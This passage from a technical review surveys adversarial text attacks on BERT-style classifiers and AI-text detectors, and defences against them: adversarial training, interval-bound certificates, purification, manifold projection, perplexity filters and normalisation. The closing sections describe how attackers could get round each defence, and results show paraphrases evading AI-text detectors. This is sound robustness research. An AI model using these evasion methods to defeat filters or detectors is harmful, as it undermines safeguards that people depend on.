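There are few direct comparisons. Moraffah and Liu compared codecs with paraphrase generators under the same kinds of feedback, but they attacked BERT and used generators older than current language models. SPARTA did better than a rewriting language model in most tests on image-segmentation models, though it used far more queries. Sultana and colleagues compared their attack with PromptAttack and with an attack that inserts instructions into the text, and Bethany and colleagues compared theirs with word and character changes, but neither group tested a codec.

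A useful experiment would give a codec, a language model and a label-only word search the same number of queries to the same prompted model, then have human readers judge which successful texts had kept their correct label. Until someone runs this experiment, the arguments for generating attacks with language models are convenience and fluency, and there is no evidence that language models find more genuine errors than a codec would.

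## Which defences hold against changed words, and which against rewritten sentences?

Most of the victim models described so far had no special protection. Every defence depends on an assumption about the attack. Adversarial training works if future attacks resemble those in the training data, and a certificate holds if the attacker uses only the substitutes it covers. Other defences rely on altered text looking different from ordinary text. Word substitution often satisfies these assumptions, but a fluent rewrite may satisfy none of them.

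### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data under their original labels. In its strict form, the developer searches for the most damaging alteration at every step and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the error on it:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L_\theta(x', y)\right]$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of permitted alterations. The inner search is an attack, and a weak one can make the defence look better than it is. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, trained film-review classifiers against HotFlip and then checked every permitted text. With up to three typos per sentence, accuracy was 74.9% under HotFlip but only 25.8% under the full check. With up to three synonym swaps, the figures were 76.8% and 74.6%. A sentence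 had at most 5,136 permitted versions with synonyms but up to 1.4 million with typos, so HotFlip had far more chances to miss a damaging one.

In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu and colleagues used a codec to write the training examples. The codec learns to rewrite reviews so that a fixed copy of the classifier mislabels them, while a second copy learns to label both the originals and the rewrites correctly. The table shows how many percentage points this training, or training on HotFlip's or TextFooler's output, added to or took from the undefended classifier's accuracy. Xu and colleagues tuned each attack to lower that classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to about 75%. TYC is a 2019 gradient attack that mostly produces gibberish.

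| Attack | Undefended accuracy | Change after training on HotFlip | Change after training on TextFooler | Change after training with the codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TYC | 75.3% | −5.8 | −2.2 | +0.7 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | −14.1 | +4.8 | +21.8 |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | −7.2 | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Codec | 74.0% | +9.2 | +12.3 | +16.0 |

Training with the codec raised accuracy by 16.0 points on the codec's own texts but by only 2.9 on TextFooler's. Training on TextFooler helped more against the codec (12.3 points) than against TextFooler itself (0.9). These results would make sense if TextFooler searched afresh against each new classifier while the codec reused what it had learned against the old one, but the paper doesn't report whether this happened.

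The codec's rewrites also stayed close to the originals, with a BLEU score of about 80 out of 100, so the experiment is weak evidence about free paraphrases. Some of the training labels may have been wrong. In a small sample from this version of the codec, annotators confirmed the original sentiment for 64% of the texts, disagreed with it for 8% and could not judge the rest.

Paraphrases can still fool a detector that was trained on them. In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to tell AI-written news from human writing. The training data included AI texts altered to pass as human, covering every type of alteration they later tested. With the threshold set so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, it caught 69.6% of AI texts with words replaced by synonyms and 51.2% of paraphrased ones.

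Wang, Xu and colleagues found that every robust training method they tried did poorly on AdvGLUE, which mixes word-level and sentence-level changes. None of these experiments trained a model only on word substitutions and then tested it on added sentences.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no permitted alteration changes the model's answer on a given text. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, and Huang and colleagues both produced such proofs with interval bound propagation. This method calculates the lowest and highest value each number in the network could take, without running the network on every altered text.

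In this example, the attacker may replace "great" with "superb" or "terrific", and "event" with "occasion", in the two-word review "Great event". The invented embeddings are (2.0, 1.0) for "great", (1.6, 1.6) for "superb", (2.2, 0.8) for "terrific", (0.3, 0.2) for "event" and (0.1, 0.5) for "occasion". The classifier adds the two words' embeddings, sums the coordinates of the result and subtracts 2. A score above zero means "positive".

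| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| "Great", "superb" or "terrific" | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| "Event" or "occasion" | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.7 to 2.5 | 1.0 to 2.1 |

The score must lie between $1.7 + 1.0 - 2 = 0.7$ and $2.5 + 2.1 - 2 = 2.6$, so all six permitted texts are certain to receive the label "positive". In a deeper network, the calculation continues from layer to layer. If the inputs to a unit with weights $a$ and bias $b$ lie between $\ell$ and $u$, its value before the activation function lies in

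$$[\mu - r,\; \mu + r], \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\, a \cdot (\ell + u) + b, \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}\, |a| \cdot (u - \ell)$$

The interval is wider than necessary because it combines the lowest first coordinate with the lowest second coordinate, even when no single word has both. The lowest score among the six texts is 1.5. If the attacker may also use "cool", with the embedding (0.4, 2.3), the lower bound falls to −0.5 and the certificate fails, although all eight permitted texts still score at least 1.2.

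The guarantee doesn't cover "The event was great". The calculation covered only two positions, each with a list of allowed words, and the new sentence has four positions and two unlisted words. If "the" and "was" each lower the score by 0.8, the sentence scores −0.1 and the classifier labels it negative, without contradicting the certificate. The guarantee doesn't cover added sentences either. Huang and colleagues state that paraphrases are outside their guarantee, and Jia and colleagues leave insertions and deletions to future work.

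Giving all synonyms the same embedding would be a simpler defence, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues grouped words with their synonyms, and with the synonyms of those synonyms, and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words fell into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They instead trained models to minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and its upper bound, which makes the intervals narrower. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a convolutional network on IMDB reviews.

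| Training | Under a genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| With interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The true accuracy against the worst permitted substitutions lies between the two columns, so it is known almost exactly for the last model. That model's defence lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

The method does not suit large models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable certificate for BERT, because the intervals widen exponentially with the number of layers. SAFER, another certified defence, does work with BERT. It classifies many copies of a text, each with random synonym swaps. According to the same paper, SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% as it became more robust. Nguyen and Luu (2022) measured no such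 drop in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, so the drop probably depends on the settings.

### Restoring ordinary text

Purification changes the input before the model classifies it. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) hides random words and uses BERT to fill the gaps. *MaskPure* (2024) does this to several copies of the text and combines the resulting classifications.

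Hiding random words in copies of the input and having BERT fill them in suits attacks that change only a few words. If an attack replaced three words and each copy hides 30% of the words, about two thirds of the copies lose at least one of the replacements ($1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$). In a rewritten sentence, the syntax as a whole may cause the error, and BERT's new words still have to fit that syntax. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) instead has a large language model rewrite the input, which can change the syntax but may also change the meaning.

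Nguyen and Luu leave the words alone and correct the vector that BERT computes from them. They assume that the vectors of ordinary texts occupy a limited region of the space, called a manifold, and that attacks push a text's vector out of it. A generator $G$ learns to produce vectors like those of ordinary texts. For a new text with vector $t$, the defence draws $k$ random inputs $z_1, \dots, z_k$, and the classifier receives the generated vector closest to $t$:

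$$\hat{t} = G(z^*, c_t), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{z \in \{z_1, \dots, z_k\}} \lVert G(z, c_t) - t \rVert$$

The code $c_t$ selects one of several separate parts of the manifold. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent, without and with the defence.

| Dataset | Unaltered text | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.4 → 94.3 | 27.9 → 50.0 | 39.0 → 55.2 |
| IMDB | 92.2 → 92.2 | 2.3 → 44.2 | 1.0 → 33.7 |
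| Yelp | 95.3 → 95.2 | 10.5 → 40.9 | 2.8 → 28.6 |

The defence helps considerably and has almost no downside, but the model still misclassifies more than half of the attacked IMDB and Yelp reviews. Random synonym swaps hardly moved a text's vector away from the manifold, but BERT-Attack's swaps did while changing the same share of words, so the displacement comes from the search for swaps that cause an error. With a generator that could not produce a manifold in separate parts, accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB fell from 33.7% to 4.3%. This may be because successful attacks end just across the boundary between two classes, and such a generator also produces vectors in the gap between them.

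Text from a codec attack could be harder to correct. If the defender passes every input through a text codec, and the attacker's decoder learned from similar texts, the defender's codec has learned to reproduce sentences like the attacker's. The attacker's sentence may therefore come back nearly unchanged and still fool the classifier. Detection has the same weakness. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) describes a detector's task as separating text on the manifold from text off it, and a good decoder writes text that is on it. Nguyen and Luu cite earlier work on images, which found that errors on the manifold are ordinary failures to generalise. Projecting text onto the manifold cannot fix those errors, because the text is already there.

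There are two reasons to doubt this, however. Codecs also produce odd sentences, such as T3's "chickens and chickens walking around", and Nguyen and Luu's defence checks the victim's own vector, so it might flag a fluent sentence that places this vector between two classes. They tested only word substitutions, so their results do not settle the question. Xu and colleagues' results do not settle it either, because their codec writes training examples and does not clean inputs.

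### Perplexity filters and normalisation

A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. Wang and colleagues suggested using GPT-2 as such a filter against T3 but left testing it to future work.

A filter that rejects high-perplexity text could catch many of Seq2Sick's texts, which had much higher perplexity than the original sentences. But Bethany and colleagues' rewritten political claims had lower perplexity than the originals, so a filter strict enough to stop them would probably reject even more of the original claims.

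An added sentence can also hide in a long text. If a review of 180 tokens has a perplexity of 50 and the attacker adds 12 tokens with a perplexity of 1,000, the whole text's perplexity is only

$$\exp\left(\frac{180 \ln 50 + 12 \ln 1000}{192}\right) \approx 60$$

The filter would therefore have to score each sentence separately.

Normalisation converts a text to a standard form, for example by turning "fo01ish" back into "foolish". PIFE, a method by Teja and colleagues, also measures how much normalisation changes the text, using embedding similarity, number of character edits, shared vocabulary, BLEU and word error rate. It gives these measurements to the classifier along with the text. The table shows the percentage of altered AI texts that each detector caught while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts.

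| Alteration | Adversarial training | PIFE |
|---|---|---|
| Word level, synonyms | 69.6 | 91.5 |
| Word level, all types mixed | 53.3 | 88.7 |
| Sentence level, paraphrase | 51.2 | 85.4 |
| Sentence level, all types mixed | 48.8 | 82.6 |

PIFE does much better at both levels, but the result may not carry over to other tasks. The data for adversarial training included altered AI texts but no altered human texts. If PIFE was trained on the same data, any sign of alteration would identify a text as AI-written. In sentiment classification, a sign of alteration doesn't show whether a review is positive.

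It is also unclear why PIFE works on paraphrases. A fluent paraphrase is already close to standard English, so normalising it should change little, and Teja and colleagues don't explain how their procedure would expose one. The threshold is uncertain too, because only a tenth of the dataset's 1,087 human texts went into the test set, where a 1% error rate allows about one mistake.

They also tested detectors that look for unusually predictable text, a common sign of AI writing. The best of these, Binoculars, caught 85.7% of AI texts when they were unaltered, 7.4% after mixed word-level changes and 0.5% after mixed sentence-level changes. This suggests that both kinds of change can strongly affect how predictable a text is, although the test did not cover perplexity filters, which look for unusually improbable text.

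### Attackers who know the defence

A certificate holds even if the attacker has the model's parameters, as long as the attacker uses only substitutes from the permitted list. An attacker who knows the list can choose a word that isn't on it. Nguyen and Luu cite a 2021 benchmark in which certified defences became much less effective when the attacker used a different set of synonyms.

Other defences need to be tested against attacks designed to get around them. Nguyen and Luu used standard word-substitution attacks, which were not designed to get around the projection. Their defence also draws new random vectors for each input, so the class probabilities can vary between queries and mislead a search that compares them. An attacker could average repeated queries, or use the generator's gradients in the search, much as T3 uses its decoder's gradients.

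Teja and colleagues describe their tests as white-box, but the alterations they list, such as replacing words with synonyms and merging sentences, need no access to the detector. They did not test an attack that learns to minimise the differences PIFE measures, which they leave to future work. An attacker facing a perplexity filter can add the filter's score to the loss. GBDA and TextGrad already include a similar penalty to keep their texts fluent.
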